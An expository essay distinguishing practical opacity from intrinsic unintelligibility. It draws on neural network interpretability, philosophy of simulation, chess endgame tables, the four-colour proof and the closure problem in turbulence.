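# Intrinsic unintelligibility and practical opacity in complex engineered systems

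## What it means to understand a machine

People may be unable to understand a machine they have built because it is practically opaque or because it is intrinsically unintelligible. A machine is practically opaque when an explanation that its investigators could understand exists, but they cannot yet find it with the resources they have. It is intrinsically unintelligible when no such explanation exists. The distinction applies to any complicated engineered system, but today it comes up mostly in discussions of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and game-playing machines.

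Neural networks are hard to understand even though everything in them can be inspected. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls such networks "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, admit that even with all this information they cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog, and that they know nobody who can. Researchers have made progress since, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still lists interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

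*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts chatbots with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but no programmer specified a chatbot's choice of one word over another in the same way. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Similarly, a gardener picks the species, the trellis and the amount of water but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

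### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of many small computing units. The standard unit multiplies each of several input numbers by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). With inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5, the sum is 0.87. The unit then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum to produce its activation. Perhaps the most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so here the activation is also 0.87.

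Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer receives numbers that encode a picture or a piece of text, and the last layer outputs, say, scores for "cat" and "dog". The layers in between are called hidden layers. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every input.

A training program, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It starts with small random values, runs the network on examples, and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each weight would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights a little that way, and repeats the cycle a very large number of times. The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville,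 explains that the examples specify what the output layer should produce but not what any hidden layer should do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

The gap in understanding therefore lies in the millions of weights that training produces, which nobody can follow. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network able to learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow such code in an ordinary course.

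### A network small enough to explain

Some networks are small enough to understand completely. One example is a network that computes "exclusive or", which means it reports whether exactly one of two inputs is on, where each input is 0 (off) or 1 (on). Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot do this. A single unit gives the second input a fixed weight in its sum, so switching that input on always moves the sum in the same direction. To compute exclusive or, it would have to raise the sum when the first input is off and lower it when the first input is on. A purely linear model fitted to the four cases by least squares outputs 0.5 for all four.

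Two hidden units are enough. *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives this solution:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The formulas and the table fully describe the network's behaviour on these inputs, but a reader could check every entry without seeing why the network works. It works because unit h1 counts the inputs that are on, and unit h2 stays at zero unless both are on. When both are on, the count is 2, and subtracting twice h2 brings it to zero.

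Someone who has the explanation can predict the effects of changes to the network and repair faults, which the table alone does not allow. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the network output 1 whenever at least one input is on, because the subtraction now brings the count of 2 down to 1. If a third input is added to both sums, the output is wrong when all three are on, because the count is 3, h2 is 2, and 3 − 4 gives −1. The explanation also makes it possible to work out the repair without trial and error: a third hidden unit, max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), added to the output with a weight of 1.

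Training would probably not have produced such convenient numbers. Gradient descent, as *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns, usually does not find clean whole-number solutions like this one, and many other sets of weights do the same job. Here is one:

h1 = max(0, 0.4 × x1 + 0.4 × x2)

h2 = max(0, 2.5 × x1 + 2.5 × x2 − 2.5)

output = 2.5 × h1 − 0.8 × h2

This network gives the same four answers by the same method of counting and cancelling, but the method is harder to spot. A patient reader can still find it when there are only two hidden units, but patience is not enough when there are billions of weights.

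The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover explanations of this kind from trained networks. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internal parts and supports claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. In the small network, an investigator who suspected that h2 handles the case of two ones could force h2 to zero and run all four inputs again. The output for two ones changes from 0 to 2 and the other three stay the same, as the explanation predicts. Behavioural testing only compares inputs with outputs, so it cannot distinguish the count-and-cancel network from a program that looks up the answer in a four-row table.

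### Rules, prediction, explanation and control

People who claim to understand a machine may mean that they know its rules, can predict what it will do, can explain why it does it, or can make it do something else. A household radio shows that someone can have some of these kinds of understanding without the others. Its owner can change the station, and can predict that turning the volume knob will make it louder, without knowing how it works inside. A clerk with the wiring diagram and the law for each component knows the rules and could calculate the current in every wire without ever seeing why the radio picks out one station among many. A radio engineer can explain that part of the circuit responds strongly to one frequency and weakly to the rest, and that tuning changes that frequency. But the engineer cannot predict the next crackle of static, or change the station if the tuning knob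 is stuck.

*What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind and reality?* credits Charles Gross with an old joke among neuroscientists about what it means to understand a machine. In the joke, researchers who want to understand radios buy a thousand of them. They pull a tube out of one, hear the radio whine, and name the tube "the whine center". They can now predict the whine and produce it on demand without knowing anything about how a radio works.

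In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, to see what they would add to a complete description of the chip. Another team had already photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors with their connections, and a simulation built from that map runs the original video games. The rules were therefore complete and prediction was perfect. In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled single transistors while the simulated chip tried to start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and some removals stopped only one game. The transistors that only one game needed belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be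 wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

None of the analyses recovered the account that students of electrical engineering learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out in an arithmetic unit and stores the result. Because respectable methods applied to complete data missed an explanation that existed, a failed search is weak evidence that a system has no explanation. The comparison with neural networks is limited, however, because engineers designed the 6502 in modules with known functions, while nobody designed the inside of a trained network.

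The value of prediction without explanation depends on what the predictor is for. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes that a model may predict well because it has captured a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can account for, or an accident of its training data, and that tests on data of the same kind may not distinguish these cases. The difference shows when conditions change, but for some purposes that hardly matters. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots, the signature, from their geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, which was reason enough to look for a theorem linking the two. The justification of the theorem does not rest on the network, so nobody needed to know how the network worked. A doctor who must defend a network's diagnosis has no such independent justification.

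Being able to explain a machine does not guarantee being able to control it either. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can identify a mechanism inside a network, confirm it by experiment, and still fail to control the behaviour it produces reliably, partly because other components may also contribute to that behaviour.

Philosophers have tried to define what understanding involves besides rules and control. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines it as having a mental model that reflects the structure of a domain and helps to predict and compress the data in it. Explaining then means passing that model to someone else. The definition fits the small network well. For two inputs, "exactly one is on" is not much shorter than a table of four rows, but for twenty inputs the same sentence replaces a table of 1,048,576 rows.

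### Levels of description

This sort of compression leaves out detail, and a gas is the classic case where it works. A litre of air at room temperature contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Each obeys the laws of mechanics, but no one could write down all their positions, let alone track their motion. An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst uses pressure and temperature instead. Pressure is the average force of molecular impacts on each unit area of wall, and temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion. Halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the number of molecules that strike each patch of wall every second, so the pressure doubles.

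A description like this, which drops most of the detail and tracks a few aggregate quantities, is called coarse-grained. It is enough to answer the question about the tank, but it can't predict where a particular molecule will be a second from now. Whether someone understands the gas therefore depends on which question they have to answer.

Computing machines can also be described at different levels. Jonas and Kording use a scheme from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio that separates the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For the small network, the problem is "exactly one of two" and the procedure is count and cancel. The weights serve as the parts, and only they differ between the tidy and untidy versions. For large networks, researchers lack mainly the procedure.

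Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the success with gases will be repeated. Gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. Their argument is about brains, but the weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either. Their other reason concerns the world rather than the machine. People know that balloons are rubber or foil, and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Such facts don't follow from any general law. A system that performs as well as a person has to store an enormous number of them, and a short description that left them out would not perform as well.

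This is a good argument that no short description could replace a capable network, but a weaker one that no short description could explain it. An account of how a network stores and retrieves facts might fit in a chapter even if the facts filled a library. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something similar when they hope that the way a brain turns its data into computation may prove understandable.

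They leave the larger question open. Someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks that is good enough for a programmer to write an image recogniser in it directly, without training. Or it may be impossible to understand a network trained on a complex task, in which case they suggest that researchers start looking for a proof. Or the explanation may be beyond humans but within reach of a more capable reasoner. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) rejects the whole inquiry, arguing that it makes no sense to seek rules for something that does not work by rules, or to ask why a given neuron gives a given result. That is false as a claim about all networks, since it is plain why h2 is 1 when both inputs are on. It might still be true of a network that handles language, but finding out requires investigation. The question is therefore whether people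 do not yet understand large neural networks or never can.

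## Opaque for now or opaque for good: the definitions

The philosopher Paul Humphreys drew a similar line for computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a system such as the climate develops. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he called the process leading from the start of a simulation to its end "epistemically opaque", on the grounds that nobody can directly inspect and check most of its steps (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*).

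Humphreys (2009) gives the formal definitions in a later article, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when it is "impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know" them all. Humphreys thinks that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they have too many steps for any person or group to reproduce.

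The plain definition is relative to an agent and a time, so a process can be opaque to one person and not to another, or stop being opaque to someone who has studied it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the example of a machine-code program that displays "hello world", which is opaque to most people who run it but not to someone who knows the processor's circuits.

The definition of essential opacity mentions only the agent and not the time, but whether a process is opaque can still depend on the time, because investigators may find a way to do without the process. Mathematicians can solve the equations of a simple pendulum on paper. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, they need a computer to calculate the motion step by step. Humphreys writes that the opacity would disappear if someone invented functions that solved such equations.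 People would then no longer need to follow the computer's steps, though they would be no better at doing so.

### What later philosophers changed

Humphreys does not say what the "relevant elements" are, and Beisbart argues that this causes a problem whether the elements are large or small. If an element of a climate simulation is the state of the whole model on a given date, there are few elements and a scientist can read them all in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

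Durán and Formanek try to remove the ambiguity by treating a simulation as a long argument from a model's assumptions to a result, so the relevant elements are the steps of the argument. A process is opaque to X at t if X does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them, that is, check them in a finite time.

They also read "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity in its everyday sense, so that a task is impossible if it exceeds a human's finite time and finite mind. If the word meant logically impossible, hardly anything would be essentially opaque, because a person could in principle check even a trillion additions. Most scientific computing is essentially opaque in the everyday sense, so trust in it has to come from elsewhere, such as a program's record of success and its performance on problems with known solutions. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes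 in Black Hole Imaging*, take a similar view of machine learning in astronomy and would trust an opaque method where other methods independently check its results.

Beisbart objects that someone could survey every step and still not understand. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and rose above 1 at the next, without seeing that the earlier value was part of the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

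He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just built and used it find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His main example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know the model's equations and its starting state, and have good reason to think the program solves the equations properly. In that sense they know why the answer is 0.44. To understand it, they would also have to be able to say how a different treatment of clouds would alter the figure, or what change would bring it down to 0.32.

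Johannes Lenhard, another philosopher of simulation, is more optimistic. He holds that modellers gain a practical kind of understanding by running a simulation many times with altered inputs, until they can anticipate what it will do. Beisbart agrees that this helps, but points out that the runs take a lot of computing and usually teach modellers to predict only the direction of a change, not its size.

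Beisbart's definition is closest to what people usually want from an explanation. But it is based on difficulty, so it puts a simulation that just takes a lot of work to understand on the same scale as one that nobody could ever understand. He chose this deliberately because he thinks that defining opacity as impossibility would leave no way to overcome it. However, anyone who wants to know whether neural networks will remain mysterious needs to know whether understanding them is difficult or impossible.

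### Secrecy, size and what a network learns

Other writers divide opacity by its causes, by the access an expert has, or by what remains unknown. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, discusses systems that sort people and their affairs, such as credit scoring and spam filters. These systems may be opaque because a company or state keeps them secret, because most people lack the technical training to read them, or because of how machine learning works at the scale that makes it useful.

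This division helps in choosing a remedy. Disclosure laws can deal with secrecy and teaching can deal with illiteracy, but neither helps much with scale. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is secret, but Doboszewski and Elder note that its documentation suggests it is simple enough to understand. The large networks that puzzle even their makers are opaque only because of their scale.

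Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, sorts systems by how well a trained expert can follow them. He calls a system tractable if it consists of operations that a computer can carry out exactly, which is true of every program. It is intelligible if an expert can inspect it piece by piece, and fathomable if a person can take in the whole and work through a prediction in reasonable time. A simple linear regression, which adds up a few weighted inputs, is all three. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, is tractable and intelligible but too big to fathom. Zerilli classes both deep networks and human beings as only tractable.

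He is trying to decide what explanation to offer someone affected by an automated decision. People justify their decisions to each other by citing beliefs and desires, and he argues that the same kind of explanation will often be enough for a machine's decisions. It may well satisfy someone refused a loan, but it might not match what the machine computed.

A third philosopher, Florian Boge, separates how a deep network learns from what it learns. Someone could follow in detail how training changed the weights of a cat recogniser and still not know whether it responds to cats' ears or to the sofas they sit on. Complexity science also studies how networks learn, but scientists who hope to learn about the world from a network's success mostly need to know what it learned. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim applies Boge's distinction to existing explanation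 methods and argues that many of them make the computation more visible but leave the learned structure largely unexplained.

None of these divisions separates opacity that more work could remove from opacity that no amount of work could. Zerilli conflates the two when he writes that neural networks have a sort of "in principle opacity" because it is "practically impossible" to see how their inputs relate to their outputs.

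### Two working definitions

Keeping them apart takes five variables:

- S, the system
- Q, the class of questions that someone wants to answer about it
- R, the reasoner who is to understand the answers
- B, the budget of time, money and computing power
- ε, the accuracy required, meaning how close the answers must be, or how often they must be right

An explanation is *adequate* if it matches how S works and answers the questions in Q to accuracy ε, including questions about slightly altered versions of S. It is *graspable* if R can hold it in mind and reason from it to the answers without running S or a copy of S. Neither Susan's complete list of computations nor a giant table of answers is graspable.

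**Intrinsic unintelligibility.** S is intrinsically unintelligible to R, for questions Q at accuracy ε, if no explanation is both adequate and graspable by R.

S is **practically opaque** to R, for questions Q, accuracy ε and budget B, if an adequate and graspable explanation exists but R cannot find it or apply it within B.

Only practical opacity depends on the budget. More money or faster computers can end it, but they cannot end intrinsic unintelligibility, because they do not change the limits of R's own memory and lifespan. Both definitions also differ from Humphreys's in requiring an explanation rather than knowledge of every element.

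Changing any one variable can change whether a system counts as intelligible. For example, a tank of gas is intelligible if we want to know whether it will burst, but if we want to know why one particular molecule is in the left half, the only explanation may be the full history of its collisions.

How opaque the climate model is depends on the accuracy required of an explanation and on the computing budget. Modellers may be able to explain why a certain change makes the sea rise further, yet have no explanation that gives the rise to the nearest centimetre. Beisbart cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on one processor to simulate a month. At that rate, a run from 1990 to 2100 takes 220 days. Running fifty variations to learn which assumptions matter would take thirty years on one processor, or 220 days on fifty. A research group with one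 processor might therefore never find a rule of thumb that a group able to afford fifty could find within a year.

Changing the reasoner has the most far-reaching effect. Suppose the shortest adequate explanation of some network involves ten thousand conditions that all affect one another. No human could reason with it, but a mind with a much larger working memory might. In that case, the network would be intrinsically unintelligible to humans but intelligible to the other mind.

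A stronger claim is that no bounded reasoner, human or not, could understand the system. Whoever makes this claim has to state the bound on the reasoner's size or time, because a large enough mind could hold any finite machine whole, along with every answer it will ever give. Two ideas from the theory of computation are relevant. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes.

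### Answers without reasons, and reasons without answers

The grid below sorts four cases by whether today's computers can calculate what the system will do and whether an explanation exists that a human could grasp. "Tractable" here means that people can get the answers they want with the resources they have. This is the word's ordinary scientific meaning, not Zerilli's.

| | Intelligible to humans | Apparently not intelligible to humans |
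|---|---|---|
| **Tractable** | The swing of a pendulum | The longest chess endings with seven pieces |
| **Not tractable** | Three bodies in orbit over long periods | Perfect play from the start of a chess game |

A pendulum of length L takes a time of about T = 2π√(L/g) to swing across and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a length of one metre this is 2.0 seconds. It is also easy to grasp why the width of a small swing hardly matters. A wider swing covers more distance, but gravity pulls the weight back harder, and the two effects almost cancel. The formula becomes less accurate as the swing widens. For a pendulum that swings ten degrees to each side it is off by only 0.2%, but for one that swings ninety degrees the true time is 18% longer.

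Three bodies that attract each other by gravity, such as three stars, obey simple laws. In 1912 Karl Sundman found an infinite series that gives their positions for almost every starting arrangement, but it converges too slowly to be useful for calculation. Computers can follow the motion step by step for a while, until small errors grow too large. If the uncertainty in the positions doubles every year, an initial error of one part in a trillion becomes as large as the system after forty years. A measurement a thousand times more precise would add only ten years to the forecast.

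Yet astronomers can explain a good deal about such a trio. The stars exchange energy whenever they pass close to each other, until one of them, usually the lightest, gains enough to escape and leaves the other two in a tighter orbit. The trio's breakup is therefore intelligible, but there is probably no explanation for the stars' exact coordinates after a century beyond the calculation itself.

Chess endings are the reverse case, because computers have the answers but people don't know the reasons for them. An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. To make one, a program starts with all the positions in which a player is checkmated. It then works backwards, labelling a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When the program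 can label no more positions this way, the rest are draws.

Chess endgame tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included, except those in which castling is still possible. There are more than 400 trillion of these positions. In one of them, the stronger side can force checkmate but needs 549 moves against the best defence. Grandmasters who play through such endings see pieces manoeuvre for hundreds of moves without visible progress, and cannot say what most of the moves are for. The program that made the tables is short and easy to understand, but people can learn from it only how the tables came to be correct, not why one move wins and another draws.

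People have learned to play some endings that once defeated them. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played a king and queen against a computer that defended with a king and rook, using a table. The position was a theoretical win, but he failed to win within the fifty moves the rules allow. After some weeks of study he tried again and succeeded on the fiftieth move. Queen against rook had been practically opaque to him. The 549-move ending may also be only practically opaque, but nobody has found principles that would make it playable.

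Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions, far too many for a table of perfect play from the opening position. A complete explanation of that play would have to cover every seven-piece ending, since a full game can lead to any of them. If those endings are intrinsically unintelligible to humans, so is perfect play from the opening.

Practical opacity can occur in either cell of the left-hand column. A system belongs in that column if a graspable explanation exists, whether or not anyone has found it. The 6502 processor is tractable and intelligible but would be practically opaque to someone who had only the neuroscientists' methods.

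### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is harder to place in the grid. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. They showed that a smallest possible counterexample would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. The computer then confirmed that each arrangement was reducible, meaning that any map containing it can be coloured if all smaller maps can. Therefore, no counterexample can exist. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reports that the list had 1,834 entries, that the computer ran for more than a month, and that nobody has yet produced a proof that a mathematician could check without a computer.

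The proof is opaque by Durán and Formanek's test, since no human can survey it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematicians knew the theorem only as scientists know the result of an experiment, because they had to rely on a machine. Tyler Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey side with him. The program did what Appel and Haken would have done by hand, only faster, and they could say at every moment which case it was checking and how. On this view, the computer extended their reasoning, much as a notebook extends a mathematician's memory.

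Duede and Davey compare this with a neural network that has learned to tell whether a graph can be coloured with four colours, and has never been wrong. If the network classified all 1,834 cases as four-colourable, mathematicians would have some evidence for the theorem but not a proof, because nobody could say what procedure the network had followed.

Burge's argument settles whether people can know that the four-colour theorem is true, but not whether they understand why. The proof is intelligible as to how it works, because the explanation in terms of a smallest counterexample is adequate and graspable. But it may not be intelligible as to why four colours are enough for every arrangement on the list, because mathematicians have only the separate checks.

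### Relative to whom, and how would anyone know?

Intrinsic unintelligibility is relative to a reasoner, which is why the definition includes one. Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that even essential opacity, as Humphreys defines it, depends on the agent as well as the process. Critics may object that nothing is then intrinsically unintelligible, but a property can be relative without being a matter of opinion or effort. Whether a person can lift a stone depends on the person as well as the stone, yet no human will ever lift one that weighs ten tonnes. Likewise, once someone has specified the reasoner, the questions and the accuracy, whether a graspable explanation exists is a fact about the system.

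Differences between individual people may not matter much either. Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that models have a core of complexity that no human can reduce, whatever their language or skill. If so, a network can be unintelligible to humans regardless of their education. The objection does defeat the unqualified claim that a network is unintelligible.

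The neuroscientists' methods failed to explain the 6502, but that failure does not show that no explanation exists. A proof can show that none exists. For about two thousand years, geometers looked for a general method for dividing an angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, and their failures did not prove that it was impossible. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. Each step with ruler and compass amounts to solving a linear or quadratic equation, but trisecting a 60-degree angle requires solving a cubic equation that no series of such steps can solve.

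Wantzel could prove this because the rules of geometry define exactly what a construction is, but nobody has an equally exact definition of what a person can grasp. Such results are easier to prove for idealised reasoners with a fixed amount of memory or a fixed number of steps, but they apply to people only as far as people resemble those reasoners.

Even without a proof that a system has no intelligible explanation, failing to find one is some evidence if the search was good. Chess players have centuries of experience and perfect tables for seven-piece endings, so their failure to explain the longest endings is fairly strong evidence. Neural network researchers have had far less time, so their failures are weaker evidence.

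People who call a system only practically opaque also have a burden of proof, because they are claiming that an understandable explanation exists. Usually the only way to show this is to produce the explanation. If nobody has explained a network, it is therefore a conjecture to call it either practically opaque or intrinsically unintelligible, and the best available evidence may come from other machines and natural processes that once seemed just as baffling.

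## Turbulence: known equations without a tractable model

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fast-flowing fluid, such as the air behind a lorry or the water in river rapids. Physicists have known the exact equations that govern how the flow changes over time since the 1840s, but no computer can simulate the air around an airliner down to its smallest eddies. Turbulence is therefore a good test of the two definitions, because ignorance of the equations can't explain the remaining puzzles.

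### The Navier-Stokes equations

For a fluid whose density stays constant, such as water or slow-moving air, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure, ρ is the density, and ν is the viscosity, which measures how strongly the fluid resists shearing. The symbol ∇ stands for rates of change from place to place. The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces per unit of mass on the right:

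- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the advection term, the acceleration of a parcel because it moves to a place where the velocity is different.
- −(1/ρ)∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- ν∇²u is friction between neighbouring layers, which evens out differences in velocity.
- f is any outside force, such as gravity.

The second line means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. The first line stands for three equations, one for each component of velocity, so the two lines together give four equations for four unknowns.

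Advection causes most of the difficulty. When water flows steadily through a hose into a narrow nozzle, the velocity at each point stays constant, so ∂u/∂t is zero. But every parcel speeds up as it enters the nozzle, and the advection term accounts for all of that acceleration. The term multiplies the velocity by its rate of change in space, so doubling all the speeds quadruples it, while the friction term only doubles. For the same reason, the sum of two solutions is not usually a solution.

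In a flow with typical speed U and size L, the advection term is roughly U²/L and the friction term roughly νU/L². Their ratio is the Reynolds number:

Re = UL/ν

When the Reynolds number is low, friction dominates and keeps the flow smooth, or laminar. Water moving at 10 centimetres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 2,000. An airliner's wing 5 metres from front to back has a Reynolds number of about 30 million at cruising speed.

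Osborne Reynolds showed the change to turbulence in 1883 by releasing a thread of dye into water flowing through a glass pipe. At low speeds the thread stayed straight, but at higher speeds it suddenly broke up and coloured the whole pipe. The speed at which the thread breaks up depends on how much the water is disturbed as it enters, and careful experimenters have kept pipe flow laminar up to Reynolds numbers of about 100,000.

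In 2011 Kerstin Avila, Björn Hof and colleagues explained when turbulence in a pipe can last. Near the threshold, it comes in separate patches called puffs, which die out or split in two at random times. Puffs split faster than they die only above a Reynolds number of about 2,040. These two rates explain why turbulence takes over the pipe, even though nobody can predict when a particular puff will die.

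### Why averaging leaves too many unknowns

Engineers rarely need the velocity at every instant. They want averages, such as the mean drag on a wing, so it seems sensible to average the equations. Reynolds did this in 1895 by splitting each velocity component into its mean and a fluctuation:

uᵢ = ⟨uᵢ⟩ + uᵢ′

Angle brackets mean an average, and i stands for any of the three directions. Products of fluctuations can have a nonzero average even though the fluctuations themselves average to zero. If the wind blows at 3 metres per second half the time and at 5 the other half, its mean speed is 4. The square of the mean is 16, but the mean of the squares is (9 + 25)/2 = 17. The difference of 1 is the mean square of the fluctuation.

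The same thing happens in the advection term, which contains products of velocities. For an incompressible fluid it equals ∂(uᵢuⱼ)/∂xⱼ, summed over the three directions j, and the average of each product is:

⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ = ⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩ + ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩

The averaged equation therefore has the same form as the original, with one term added at the end:

∂⟨uᵢ⟩/∂t + ⟨uⱼ⟩∂⟨uᵢ⟩/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ)∂⟨p⟩/∂xᵢ + ν∇²⟨uᵢ⟩ + ⟨fᵢ⟩ − ∂⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩/∂xⱼ

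The new quantities ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩ are the Reynolds stresses. Three directions give nine products, but the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so only six are different: ⟨u₁′²⟩, ⟨u₂′²⟩, ⟨u₃′²⟩, ⟨u₁′u₂′⟩, ⟨u₁′u₃′⟩ and ⟨u₂′u₃′⟩. They bring the number of unknowns to ten, but there are still only four equations. The stresses describe a real transfer of momentum. When an eddy carries a parcel of air from a fast layer into a slow one, the parcel's extra momentum speeds up the slow layer.

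Deriving equations for the stresses introduces more unknowns. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original leaves an equation for the fluctuations. Multiplying this by another fluctuation and averaging again gives an equation for each stress. In these new equations, the advection term contributes products of three fluctuations, ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′uₖ′⟩, of which ten are different, and there are further unknowns that involve pressure and friction. Equations for the ten triple products contain fifteen quadruple products, and so on without end. Averaging the equations of a turbulent flow therefore always leaves more unknowns than equations, which is called the closure problem.

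A single equation with a squared term, du/dt = −u², is enough to produce the whole pattern. Averaging it gives:

d⟨u⟩/dt = −⟨u⟩² − ⟨u′²⟩

The equation for the new unknown is:

d⟨u′²⟩/dt = −4⟨u⟩⟨u′²⟩ − 2⟨u′³⟩

The average of the cube is also unknown, and its equation contains the average of the fourth power. But the original equation has a simple solution, u = u₀/(1 + u₀t), where u₀ is the starting value. If half of the starting values are 1 and half are 3, then after one unit of time they are 0.5 and 0.75, and their average is 0.625. Ignoring the fluctuations and starting from the average of 2 would give 0.667. The endless chain of unknowns comes from the method of averaging and doesn't prove that the averages can't be calculated. For turbulence, however, nobody has found a formula that avoids it.

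### What full simulation would cost

Direct numerical simulation avoids averaging altogether. A computer divides the fluid into a fine grid and calculates the velocity at every point, one short step of time after another. The grid has to be fine enough for the smallest eddies, whose size η depends on the viscosity and on D, the energy that each kilogram of fluid turns into heat per second:

η = (ν³/D)^(1/4)

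Experiments show that D is roughly U³/L. Substituting this gives L/η ≈ Re^(3/4), which is the number of grid points needed along each side, so a three-dimensional grid needs about Re^(9/4) points. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), because the fluid should not cross more than about one grid cell per step, so the total computation grows as Re³.

At a Reynolds number of 10,000, this requires about a billion grid points and a thousand time steps to simulate the fluid crossing the region once. Doubling the Reynolds number requires 4.8 times as many points and 1.7 times as many steps, or eight times as much computation. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the highest Reynolds number they could simulate in a given time would double only every six years.

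The formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ grid points for the airliner's wing, and the true requirement is higher because of the thin layer of air next to the surface. One of the largest fluid simulations of 2025, by a team led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, modelled the exhaust of a rocket booster with 33 engines on a grid of 200 trillion points. The wing would need several hundred times as many points, and even the rocket simulation did not resolve the smallest eddies.

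Engineers use models that replace some of the eddies with estimates. The kind that needs the least computation solves only the averaged equations and estimates the Reynolds stresses from the mean flow. Most such models follow Joseph Boussinesq's 1877 proposal that eddies mix momentum much as viscosity does, only more strongly. A popular version calculates the strength of this "eddy viscosity" as 0.09 × K²/D, where K is the energy of the fluctuations per kilogram and D is the rate at which that energy turns into heat. The 0.09 comes from measurements on simple flows. Such models work well for an airliner in cruise, when the air follows the wing closely, but they are unreliable near stall, when the flow breaks away from the surface.

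Large-eddy simulation calculates the big eddies and models only those smaller than the grid cells. This is safer because the big eddies depend on the shape of the aircraft, while small ones are much alike everywhere. Close to the skin, though, even the important eddies are tiny, so engineers usually add a separate model there.

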